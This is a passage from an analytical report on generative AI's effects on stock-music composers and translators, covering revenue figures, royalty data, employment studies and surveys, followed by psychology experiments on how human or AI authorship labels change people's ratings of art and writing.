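Company accounts bear more directly on whether music libraries are losing customers to AI. Epidemic Sound's revenue fell by 5% in 2025, to SEK 1,828 million (roughly $190 million), after reported growth of 29% in 2024. The company blames a stronger Swedish krona, which reduces the value of foreign sales, and a change in how YouTube distributes royalties when people use Epidemic's music without a licence. In constant currency, revenue rose by 3%, according to Epidemic Sound's *Epidemic Group publishes 2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* (2026).

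The detailed figures mostly support that explanation. Sales that Epidemic books gradually over a contract, which include subscriptions, were SEK 1,049 million in both years. The whole decline came from sales it books at a single moment, which include the YouTube money but also single-track licences. Epidemic also discloses, without naming either, that one customer brought in SEK 434 million in 2024 and one brought in SEK 318 million in 2025. If both are YouTube's owner, Google, the SEK 116 million drop is slightly more than the fall in total net sales.

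Growth then picked up to 10% in constant currency in the first half of 2026, with higher sales to both businesses and individual video-makers. So a large library of human-made music was still gaining revenue well after good music generators had become cheap. Epidemic owns its whole catalogue and can promise clients that nobody will pursue them for copyright infringement, an advantage that smaller libraries may lack. This protection also matters to buyers of stock images. The annual report still lists competition from generative AI among the company's main risks.

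Epidemic's composers may not benefit from its growth. The company has bought other businesses and now sells AI tools alongside its catalogue. One of them, Adapt, lets customers alter parts of an existing track, such as the drums. If customers can keep reshaping old tracks, the library needs fewer new ones. Epidemic set up a $1 million bonus pool for artists whose work customers adapt, equivalent to about $18 a track if spread over the whole catalogue. Its music purchases fell from SEK 115 million in 2024 to SEK 111 million in 2025. Exchange rates could explain a change that small, but music purchases are the figure to track because they are closer than revenue to what composers receive.

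### What composers report

The collecting society PRS for Music collected £1.24 billion in 2025, up 7.7%, and paid out £1.07 billion, up 4.9%, according to RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties*. Stock composers depend more on broadcasting than these totals suggest, and royalties from television and radio rose by only 0.2%, to £111.8 million, which is a fall after inflation. Video-on-demand royalties grew by 20.1%, to £77.2 million, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry*. Viewers moving from scheduled television to streaming would produce this pattern even if AI had no effect.

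These sums cover everything from chart hits to library music, and a society can report record income while many members earn very little. In 2025, PRS paid 4,541 writers for the first time, a total of £1.96 million, or an average of about £430 each.

In a PRS survey from January 2026, 79% of responding members said they worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points from 2023, and 76% thought AI could harm creators' livelihoods (Harteam Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*). About 2,630 members replied, fewer than 2% of the total, and worried members may have been more likely to respond. The reported answers concern competition and possible harm, not earnings, and a composer who has plenty of work now can reasonably worry about next year.

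In May 2026 The American Dollar, an American ambient instrumental duo, sued Suno, alleging that it had trained its software on their recordings without permission and that their licensing revenue had fallen by nearly 80% since Suno launched. Complete Music Update's *Suno sued again* (2026) reports that sync licensing had been their largest source of income for almost twenty years, with clients including Apple, Colgate and *CSI: Miami*.

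The duo make the kind of music that generators are likely to replace first, because it has no singer whom an audience might recognise and usually plays in the background. The size of their loss also makes ordinary bad luck a less likely explanation. But American courts consider harm to the market when they decide whether copying was fair use, so the duo have a strong legal reason to attribute the whole decline to Suno. The complaint relies on timing, and other things changed in the same period. Epidemic, for instance, grew 29% in 2024, and some clients who stopped buying individual licences from the duo may have switched to a cheap subscription library full of human-made music.

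### The 2024 forecasts

Campaigners most often quote a figure from a study that CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned from PMP Strategy. The study estimates that AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a loss of about €4 billion in that year. PMP based its displacement rates on interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. These people know the business well, but many represent the creators who stand to lose income, and nobody in 2024 could observe how clients would behave in 2028.

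Roberto Neri, who leads The Ivors Academy, a body for British songwriters, responded that songwriters and media composers "face losing nearly a quarter of their income," according to Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators*. PMP forecasts slower growth, though, rather than the cut from today's earnings that his wording suggests. It expects creators' collections to rise from about €10 billion in 2023 to about €12 billion in 2028 with AI, compared with about €16 billion without it. They would grow by roughly 4% a year instead of 10%. The increase at PRS therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but it doesn't confirm it either, since PRS is one society and PMP expects €4 billion of its €10 billion cumulative loss to fall in 2028 alone.

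The forecast for streaming is easier to check, and so far it looks too high. PMP projected that AI music would bring in about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* reports that AI music made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in September 2025, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Services that recommend AI tracks may have been closer to the projection, but they would have needed about ten times Deezer's share to match it, even counting the fraudulent streams.

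PMP predicts in its summary that AI will account for around 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028. The underlying estimate is 57% and covers all music for business use, including social media, shops and brands, so it isn't really a forecast for libraries. Epidemic's results to mid-2026 show little sign of a change on that scale, though the rest of the market could be moving faster. The 24% figure counts only money that passes through collecting societies, which leaves out the upfront payments and buyouts that many stock composers depend on. Even if PMP is right about royalties, the figure could miss much of the damage to these composers or overstate it.

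### Finding out where the clients went

Direct evidence on stock music is thin, especially compared with the millions of stock images Goldberg and Lam studied. The most useful missing data are music libraries' monthly records of what each client licensed, starting before Suno's launch. A client who stops licensing may have closed down, joined a cheaper library or begun to generate music. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether the client still publishes videos and what music is in them. Epidemic already sells software that can identify the music in a company's videos.

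Researchers could also use such records to compare licences for instrumental mood music with licences for famous songs. A car company that wants a particular 1970s hit in its advert can't replace it with generated music, so if AI is the cause of a decline, licences for famous songs should fall less. If both fall by similar amounts, shrinking advertising budgets are a likelier explanation. To learn what happened to composers, researchers would have to follow their individual incomes, as with illustrators, and count upfront payments as well as royalties.

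Broadcasting may offer the quickest test of whether AI is replacing human composers. A long-running quiz show has a cue sheet for every episode, going back well before AI music generators, and its need for music hardly changes from one series to the next. If the minutes credited to human composers fall while the show uses as much music as before, something else has replaced their work, and the producer will be able to identify it.

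## Translation

Machine translation became usable well before machines could illustrate or compose usably, so translation gives a longer record of what happens to a trade afterward. The record is also better than the one for stock music, because governments count translators and at least one large freelance website shows every worker's past jobs.

### How agencies moved to post-editing

The first serious attempt at machine translation ran on an IBM 701 computer in 1954. In 1966 an American report cast doubt on whether the idea would work, and research funding shrank. The Oxford economist Frey recounts in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that Google Translate appeared in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Google rebuilt it around a neural network in 2016, which greatly improved the output. It now translates about a trillion words a month, according to the Swedish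 news article *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026).

Professional translators first used a milder form of automation around 2000, when they began working with "translation memory" programs such as Trados, which suggest wording from earlier translations. The developers promised that these tools would only assist translators, according to *Are Translators Necessary* (2025), a Latin American Literature Today essay arguing against AI translation.

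Once machine drafts were good enough to correct, many of the agencies that pass work from clients to freelancers stopped paying people to translate from scratch. They now run the text through a machine and pay a freelancer a lower rate to fix the result, a job called post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times for its 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half.

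Some clients then stop using human translators altogether. In China, technology alone now handles nearly 30% of translation jobs, post-editing accounts for about 40%, and people working in more traditional ways do the remaining 30% or so. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, takes these figures from a talk by Peng Tianyang, a dean at Beijing International Studies University. Peng also noted that the industry's output shrank in 2025, although the official figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people in the trade still grew by 0.9% a year, so there was less money per person.

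Translation prices in China seem to have fallen steeply, but the usual comparison exaggerates the drop. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in earlier years with 150 to 200 or less now, but the older rate was for high-end work in 2017 and the newer one is for ordinary work. Anna, the translator who supplied the older rate, now specialises in medicine and charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Her company's income halved when the pandemic stopped conferences in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and has since mostly recovered.

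### An hour's pay under both systems

Few per-word rates are published. *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, 2026), a mailing-list post quoting the website Boing Boing, gives $0.15 to $0.30 for human translation and $0.05 to $0.15 for post-editing. It also puts post-editing at 50% to 70% of the old rate, but its per-word ranges work out to between a third and a half. The Financial Times examples are also closer to the lower share.

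Suppose a translator works at 400 words an hour and used to earn 15 cents a word. An agency now offers her half that per word to post-edit machine translations.

| | Rate per word | Words an hour | Income an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | $0.15 | 400 | $60 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | $0.075 | 800 | $60 |
| Post-editing, 50% faster | $0.075 | 600 | $45 |
| Post-editing, no faster | $0.075 | 400 | $30 |

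To earn the same per hour after the rate cut, she has to work twice as fast here and more than three times as fast at Čermoch's agency. She may manage that with a good machine draft of a simple manual, but may not with a poor draft of a contract, because she has to compare the draft with the original and trust neither. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing is two or three times harder than translating. If it also took twice as long as translating, she would earn $15 an hour before expenses. The lowest-paid tenth of employed translators in the United States earn $17.82 or less, according to O*NET's *National Wages*.

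Even a translator who doubles her speed can lose half her income if her rate per word halves. If her agency has 10,000 words a week for her, she used to earn $1,500 in 25 hours and now earns $750 in 12.5 hours. She needs twice as many words to make up the difference, and so does every other translator who has sped up.

These rates don't show how much of the saving reaches clients. If the agency used to charge 25 cents a word and now charges 15, the translator's share of the price falls from 60% to 50%. If it still charges 25, her share falls to 30%.

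### Jobs that never appeared

The best-known estimate of machine translation's effect on employment concerns Google Translate, not ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, using local interest in Google Translate as a measure of its use. Employment of translators and interpreters grew less in markets where use grew more. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills in other occupations also weakened.

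Simply comparing places could mislead, because a city that is attracting immigrants may use Google Translate heavily and also hire more translators, which would hide any harm to translators' jobs. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects translators' jobs only by changing how much people in a place use Google Translate. As a hypothetical example, if fast mobile internet had reached some towns early for reasons unrelated to language, researchers could look only at the extra use of the app that this caused. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo tests, which apply the same analysis where machine translation should make no difference. An apparent effect there would suggest another cause. Both checks supported the original result.

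Frey estimates that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The profession had 78,300 jobs in 2023, according to official figures, so it might otherwise have been about a third larger. Most of the 28,000 are jobs that were never created, rather than jobs that people lost. *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a 2024 article from NPR's *Planet Money* published by Michigan Public, reports that American employment of translators and interpreters rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, so the headcount alone would not have shown any harm from machine translation in those years.

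The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from local differences to a national total. Translators often work for clients elsewhere. If a firm in a city that uses Google Translate heavily stops hiring a translator who lives in a city that doesn't, the loss is counted in the translator's city, and the comparison understates the effect. A shock that hits every city equally, such as a big agency's nationwide switch to post-editing, doesn't show up in the comparison.

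Frey also notes that the translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, while translators worried about their future. He calls this an expansion, but the 10% growth was less than American inflation over those nine years.

### Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT

Data from freelance websites follow individual jobs, so they avoid the problem of distant clients. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* uses Google's neural translation system, which covered only some languages, as a natural experiment. Translation jobs in those languages fell considerably on one large platform, more so for standardised work than for creative work.

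In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) studied how the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected freelance translators. They matched translators on a freelance platform with construction designers of similar experience, pay and ratings, for a sample of 2,276 people. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed between May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. Translators took on 9.0% fewer translation jobs, and earned 29.7% less from them, than if they had followed the designers' trend. The fall in jobs deepened after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

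The earnings figure is less precise than it looks. Before matching, the translators had accepted translation work in only about a fifth of the months covered. The analysis uses the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so it must adjust the months without earnings, usually by adding a dollar to every month's total. A translator who goes from $100 to nothing then affects the result far more than one who goes from $1,000 to $500. The direction of the result is credible, but the figure does not mean that a typical translator earned 30% less.

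Web developers on the same platform gained work. Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which AI lets a freelancer finish jobs faster but also takes away some of her customers. While AI is fairly weak, the first effect is larger and each improvement raises her income. Beyond what they call the inflection point, the second effect is larger and further improvements lower her income. None of the thirteen markets they examined went from being harmed by the first ChatGPT to benefiting from GPT-4. Two releases a few months apart are a limited test, but the pattern fits translation's longer history, in which tools that helped translators led to tools that replaced them. On this view, AI may not yet have passed the inflection point for the Chinese illustrators whose commissions multiplied after the NovelAI leak.

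The decline continued after 2023. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to Oxford Internet Institute data in the Financial Times newsletter. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such studies and found that demand for replaceable skills like writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, which puts the drop in translation projects at the upper end of the range.

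Newer data from the freelance site Upwork suggest a slower decline or a small remaining market. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, lists the fifteen kinds of work whose share of job posts fell most between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Translation is not among them, so any loss was less than 0.09 percentage points, the smallest drop on the list. But translation makes up perhaps half a percent of posts, so even a loss that small could be a heavy fall for the category.

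### Official statistics and a survey in Quebec

American employment figures now show a decline. The earlier numbers come from Slator, a news site for the language industry, and the latest come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*.

| | Jobs in the United States | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 |
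| 2026, as officials forecast in 2017 | 80,300 | |

Employment in translation fell by about 6% between 2023 and 2025, and officials expect only 1,500 more jobs by 2035. Pay rose by 30% between 2016 and 2025, slightly less than consumer prices. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, whereas Slator put their median wage in 2024 about 20% above the median for all workers. Both can be true because a small number of very high earners pull the economy-wide average well above the median.

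These statistics combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech. If a hospital hires two interpreters and a software company dismisses two translators, the total does not change. Text translation has therefore probably done worse than the table shows.

Surveys describe the work itself better, although people with strong feelings are more likely to answer them. In early 2024, 36% of translators who answered a survey by Britain's Society of Authors had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). Almost two years later, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed the members of Quebec's professional association for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). Respondents often complained of lost work, and more agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards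 post-editing. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 17.8% were undecided. In a French survey from 2022, only 9% were considering a change of career, though that question didn't mention AI.

Only 175 of some 2,750 members finished the Quebec questionnaire, which took over half an hour. It also missed anyone who had already left. Still, the largest group of respondents, 44%, had mixed feelings about AI, so hostility was far from uniform. Nearly half had more than twenty years' experience and only 2% had two years or less.

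There may be few new translators to replace them. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise students on work placements, 13 were no longer willing to and another 10 had become less willing. In China, agencies now prefer translators with years of experience, and the simple jobs that used to train beginners pay as little as 30 yuan per 1,000 characters. Experienced translators are also leaving low-paid work. On the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, they were more likely to quit than newer translators, and many told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing. The veterans who do well, like Anna, tend to have their own clients.

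### What clients buy from a human translator

Human translators are left with the hard and sensitive texts. A Swiss translator quoted in Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* says that clients already machine-translate the easy ones. Courts, hospitals, armies and companies with contracts to sign still use human translators.

Most of this demand is for accuracy and for someone to answer for mistakes. Suppose a hospital can pay $200 for a person to translate a consent form or $20 for a machine to do it, and a serious error would cost the hospital $50,000. If the person makes such an error once in 1,000 forms and the machine once in 100, the expected cost of errors per form is $50 for the person and $500 for the machine. The human translation is cheaper, with a total cost of $250 compared with $520. If the machine improves to one error in 500, its total falls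 to $120 and the hospital should switch. A hospital with a provenance premium would pay extra for the person even if both were equally accurate and an insurer covered the errors of both.

In 2024 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, said that people translated every button in its app, such as "quit" and "purchase now", while machines drafted much of the course material for people to check. Button text is easy to translate, and customers don't know or ask who translated it, but millions of them see it and a mistake could cost sales. Von Ahn also wanted a consistent, playful tone that AI had not mastered.

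Legal duties to provide translation protect translators less than they might seem to. The American Civil Rights Act obliges bodies such as courts and schools to provide language services, but they owe that duty to the people who need the translation. Canada has two official languages, yet its federal Translation Bureau plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030. Rules that require a certified translator offer stronger protection, but a certified translator can post-edit machine output, so the job could shrink to a careful reading and a signature. Unlike a certificate of human authorship, her certification shows that she is competent, not who did the work.

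Better machine translation may also weaken the case for checking. Colliander warns that errors become harder to find as machine text sounds more natural. This should make good checkers more valuable, but clients who can't see the errors may decide they don't need a checker. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the raw output.

Interpreting is the kind of translation where people most plausibly prefer a human for reasons beyond accuracy. Ana Guerberof Arenas, a translation researcher quoted in the University of Groningen's *Menselijke vertalers blijven nodig* (2025), says that a doctor who suspects a major medical problem wants a human interpreter. This is partly from fear of error, but a patient hearing a frightening diagnosis may want a person in the room even if a phone would translate every word correctly. How much anyone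 would pay for that is unknown.

### AI translation of novels

Literature is a better place to look for a provenance premium, because a clumsy sentence in a novel doesn't endanger anyone and readers often care about the people behind a book. Publishers have begun to try AI translation, and *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. Amazon offers Kindle Translate to self-published authors, GlobeScribe sells AI translation to small publishers, and Japan's Shogakukan has an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels, a genre of illustrated fiction. Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, has announced AI-assisted translation.

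Ferstler and colleagues tested how readers respond to human and AI translations when they don't know which is which. They took the openings of fifteen recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, about thirty pages each in the published English translations, and had AI agents translate, review and revise the same pages. Fifteen keen readers compared the two versions of two books each. They chose to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, a lead that could be due to chance. When they later compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, which is much stronger evidence of a preference.

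The human translators' advantage was mainly consistency. Readers marked a lot of poor wording in 42% of the machine's passages but only 12% of the human ones. Results also varied by book, with readers choosing the machine's passages 4% of the time for one novel and 88% for another. The AI subscriptions for the whole experiment cost $400, while human translation of the fifteen excerpts would cost about $17,000 at 15 cents a word. Given that difference, a publisher may well use the machine translation and pay an editor to fix only the worst passages.

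These preferences can't be a provenance premium, because readers couldn't tell which translation was the machine's. After reading both, they identified it in only 17 of 30 cases, about what they would achieve by guessing. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine's. Most had expected AI to be worse or easier to spot, so they may have assumed that the better version was human. Some may also have begun to suspect that a version was the machine's and then enjoyed it less, which would be a label effect even though neither version was labelled. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody had to pay for either version. The novels were also critically acclaimed, and their readers may care more about style than buyers of light novels do.

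The publishers' trials don't isolate a premium for human translation either. An author who publishes her own 80,000-word romance would have to pay $12,000 for a human translation at 15 cents a word. Many such books would not be translated without AI, so their sales are little help in estimating what readers would pay for a human translation. To measure the premium, a publisher would have to sell the same edited text under two descriptions, one naming a human translator and the other naming AI. That would be dishonest unless the buyers had agreed to take part in an experiment.

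Readers who care about human work may not care whether the translator is human. Someone who would never buy a novel written by AI could still buy an AI translation of a Japanese crime novel, because a person invented the plot and characters. If she pays extra for a story made by a person, she is paying for the author's work.

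## How believing in a human maker changes what people like

The readers who compared translations of novels nearly always believed that a human had translated the version they preferred. This belief may have made them enjoy that version more, or they may have assumed it was human because they enjoyed it. Psychologists have mostly studied the first possibility, by measuring how labeling a work as human or AI-made changes how much people like it.

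### The same picture with a different maker

In a typical label experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see a painting labelled as either human-made or AI-made. If the two groups' average ratings of the same painting differ by more than chance would explain, the label must have caused the difference. In an early experiment from 2020, Ragot, Martin and Cojean found that paintings labelled as human-made scored slightly higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning, according to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025).

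A larger series of six experiments, run between 2017 and 2023, had 2,965 participants. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures on scales from 1 to 7. Half the pictures, chosen at random, were labeled as made by AI and the rest as made by a human. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, but by 0.45 points for how expensive a picture looked. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told AI pictures from human ones without the labels.

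In the second experiment, no participant saw both labels. Pictures with an AI label still looked less expensive and less skilful than the same pictures with no label, but there was no clear difference in how colourful or complex they seemed. Part of the first result therefore probably came from showing people both labels, which invites comparison and may hint at what the researchers expect. The AI label didn't turn people against the pictures altogether, since 87% of those who saw it still thought the vast majority of the pictures were art.

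The AI label had its biggest effects on participants' estimates of a painting's monetary value and of the time it took to make, which fell by 62% and 77% in the last experiment. The participants were guessing and weren't buying anything.

### Human art looks better after AI art

The same series also found a contrast effect, in which seeing AI art first raises the ratings of human art. In the third experiment, 405 people rated two paintings in turn. When the second painting was labeled as human-made, it scored higher if the first was labeled as AI-made than if the first was also labeled as human-made. Suppose a landscape labeled as human-made scores 5.0 after another human-labeled painting and 5.3 after an AI-labeled one. The extra 0.3 points come only from the comparison, since the landscape and its label are the same.

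The researchers found the effect again among 789 people who rated creativity, and then among a representative sample of 709 Americans who saw a wider set of pictures. People's opinions of AI made little difference. Other researchers have also found a gap mainly when people see both kinds of art together, and they attribute it to higher ratings for human art rather than lower ratings for AI art.

Comparison also changes how much credit an artist gets for work made with AI. In the sixth experiment, everyone saw a painting described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI program. People who had just seen a painting labelled as AI-made credited the artist with 54% of the work, while those who had just seen one labelled as human-made credited the artist with 37%.

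The contrast effect gives human artists some reason for optimism, but the experiments tested only the next picture a person saw. Someone who scrolls past hundreds of AI pictures a day might value human work more, or might stop noticing the difference. Higher ratings also don't necessarily increase sales. The stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied showed labelled AI pictures alongside photographs, and sales of conventional pictures still fell by about 30%.

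### How large and how consistent the effect is

The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combines the results of experiments in which people knew or believed that AI had helped to make a picture. Its search covered experiments published from January 2017 to September 2024, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026).

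| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Effect of believing AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual features, such as colour | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |
| Feelings, beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |

Psychologists usually call an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of about 0.5 moderate. If we pick at random one person who saw a human label and one who saw an AI label, the person who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 56 times in 100 with a small effect and 64 times in 100 with a moderate one, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. So the label shifts the average, but many people who see an AI label still rate a picture higher than others who see a human label.

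The results varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger among older people, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. In some settings it nearly disappeared. De Rooij suggests that the age difference reflects a generational shift, in which case the bias should weaken as younger people replace older ones. But a single comparison of ages can't distinguish a generational difference from an effect of ageing, since today's 25-year-olds may grow less tolerant of AI art by the time they are 60.

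Many experiments also described AI unrealistically. In the six-experiment series, one label credited a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord." Artists more often use AI as a material or a tool, and De Rooij told Dolan that presenting it as an independent artist may provoke a stronger reaction than real artworks would. De Rooij plans follow-up studies in galleries and museums, with the first results due in late 2026.

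Readers rate creative writing slightly lower when they are told that AI was used, and this effect has proved hard to remove. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, first reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, though it lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. The same researchers then ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* and found that disclosure lowered ratings of creative writing more generally. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. That would take a story from 5 points to about 4.7, a difference that could easily go undetected in a smaller study.

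Their *Online Appendix* describes a long search for conditions that would change the effect. They tried poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. In one experiment the AI label did less harm to stories about aliens, but a repeat with 3,510 people didn't confirm it. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait strengthened the effect in one experiment and had no clear influence in the next two.

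The last experiment used five prize-winning stories written by people from 2018 to 2022, so poor AI writing couldn't have caused the result. Readers rated the stories' appeal about 0.39 points lower if they believed AI had written them, and lower by the same amount if they believed a person had written them using AI. An author who admitted using AI only for help would therefore have lost as much appeal as one who used it for everything.

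These experiments ended in June 2024. Since then, AI work has improved and people have seen far more of it, so the effect may be larger or smaller in 2026.

### Why the label matters

How long the label effect lasts depends on its cause. Anger about models trained on copied pictures could fade if AI companies paid for their training data, but a wish for contact with another person might remain however good AI pictures became.

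Researchers usually investigate causes by asking participants further questions, such as how much effort a story seemed to take, and then comparing people who gave the same answer. If the label no longer makes a difference among them, effort seems to explain its effect. This test, called mediation analysis, has a serious weakness. People who dislike a story because of its label may rate it low on everything. In one of the writing experiments, six qualities, including effort, authenticity and emotion, each seemed to explain the whole effect on its own, though not all of them can be the real cause.

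#### Effort

People find it hard to judge the quality of a painting or a poem directly, so they often use the effort that went into it as a clue. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the research, reports that people like and value a work more when they believe the artist spent more time on it. Since people assume AI works quickly, they may rate its pictures lower for that reason alone.

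In two of the writing experiments, the AI label raised ratings once the researchers took perceived effort into account. Readers who thought that two stories had taken equal effort tended to prefer the one they believed AI had written. But effort may matter more for some judgements than for others. In an experiment with paintings, perceived effort affected how strongly the label changed ratings of liking and beauty, but not ratings of profundity or worth.

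Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, found that an artist's collaboration with AI lowered people's opinion of a work less when she had trained the software on pictures she chose than when she had typed a request into a ready-made generator. Training the software takes more effort but also gives her more control over the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people valued the effort or the control. *Struggle Premium* points out that most earlier studies didn't separate the particular signs of effort that people respond to. A cleaner test would vary the maker and the hours independently. If effort is what matters, people should rate a picture that took a person ten minutes no higher than one that took an AI program ten minutes.

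#### Contact with another mind

Someone who reads a poem about grief may want to know that the poet has grieved. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) summarises research in which people saw AI as less able than human artists to act and to experience things. The less mind they saw in the AI, the less they appreciated its art. Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon studied whether AI works help people take another person's perspective, and found that these works arouse less empathy than human works, according to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*.

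A related factor is authenticity, or whether a work expresses its maker. It was the most consistent explanation in the writing experiments, accounting for the effect every time the researchers measured it. This explanation also fits Messer's finding that people minded AI more when it carried out an artist's idea than when it suggested one. The effect was weaker for commercial art such as stock images, which people don't expect to express much about anyone. This may help explain why labelled AI pictures sold about as readily as photographs in Goldberg and Lam's stock library.

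Direct attempts to change people's beliefs about the AI's mind have been less successful. In one of the writing experiments, some of the 1,526 participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, but the label effect was no smaller among them. This counts against the idea that the effect occurs only because people underestimate how well AI handles emotion. People may still want contact with a person, because software can be good at recognising grief without having lost anybody.

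#### A belief that creativity is human

Some people may rate AI art lower because they believe only humans can be creative. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who judged the same work less creative when it was labeled as AI-made and then felt less awe. In the third experiment, only people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human showed this bias, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*.

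Nobody assigned participants their beliefs at random. People who reserve creativity for humans may also be older or more attached to traditional art, and either could produce the same result. *Defending humankind* argues that AI art threatens people's view of humans as unique, but two of the writing experiments measured a sense of threat to identity, and it didn't explain the label effect. People can believe that only humans are creative without feeling threatened by AI.

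#### Objections to how the models are trained

Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, ran three experiments on moral objections to AI art, each with 100 participants. In the first, participants saw 40 AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants also read a short explanation of how an AI system learns from a large collection of art and the artists' names. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when somebody made money or won acclaim from them.

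It is unclear whether they also liked the pictures less. Bara writes in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* that the pictures' aesthetic appeal did not change. But according to the abstract of the study, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, the explanation reduced both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal where money or artistic status was involved. Even a clear fall in appeal wouldn't show that moral objections cause the label effect, because everyone in that experiment saw only AI pictures.

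Moral objections to AI training probably don't fully explain the label effect. It appeared in experiments from 2017 and 2018, years before image generators became widely available and artists began to campaign about training data. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* likewise argues that concerns about appropriation, jobs and copyright don't cover the full range of reactions. Objections to training could still have strengthened the effect since 2022.

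### When there is no label

Most pictures online have no reliable label, and without one the preference for human work can disappear or reverse. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people who saw no labels preferred AI pictures to human paintings in a similar style. They may still have guessed who made each one.

In the AI Art Turing Test, which a blogger ran in late 2024, 11,123 participants guessed whether 50 pictures were made by humans or AI. Human artists made 24 of them, ranging from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations. The other 26 came from people who make AI art, and the blogger left out any with obvious faults such as deformed hands. The median score was 60%. Participants judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures to be human. They also named a favourite at the end.

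Chen and colleagues reanalysed answers from the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had also guessed who made it. These people judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

A raw comparison like this could mislead, because some people call almost everything human and almost everyone misjudges some pictures. The researchers adjusted for both. Suppose half of all participants think a picture is human-made, and one woman says "human" 5 percentage points more often than average. Her expected chance of calling it human is 55%. If the picture is her favourite, the chance rises to about 77%, because being a favourite adds 22.1 points on average.

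The link between liking a picture and believing a human made it was positive for all 50 pictures. It was almost the same for favourites made by AI (21.8 points) as for those made by humans (22.4 points), so people weren't simply recognising the human pictures and liking them. Famous paintings didn't explain the link either, since it was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before. It was as strong among people who said they looked mainly for small errors, such as extra fingers, as among those who said they took good or creative art to be human.

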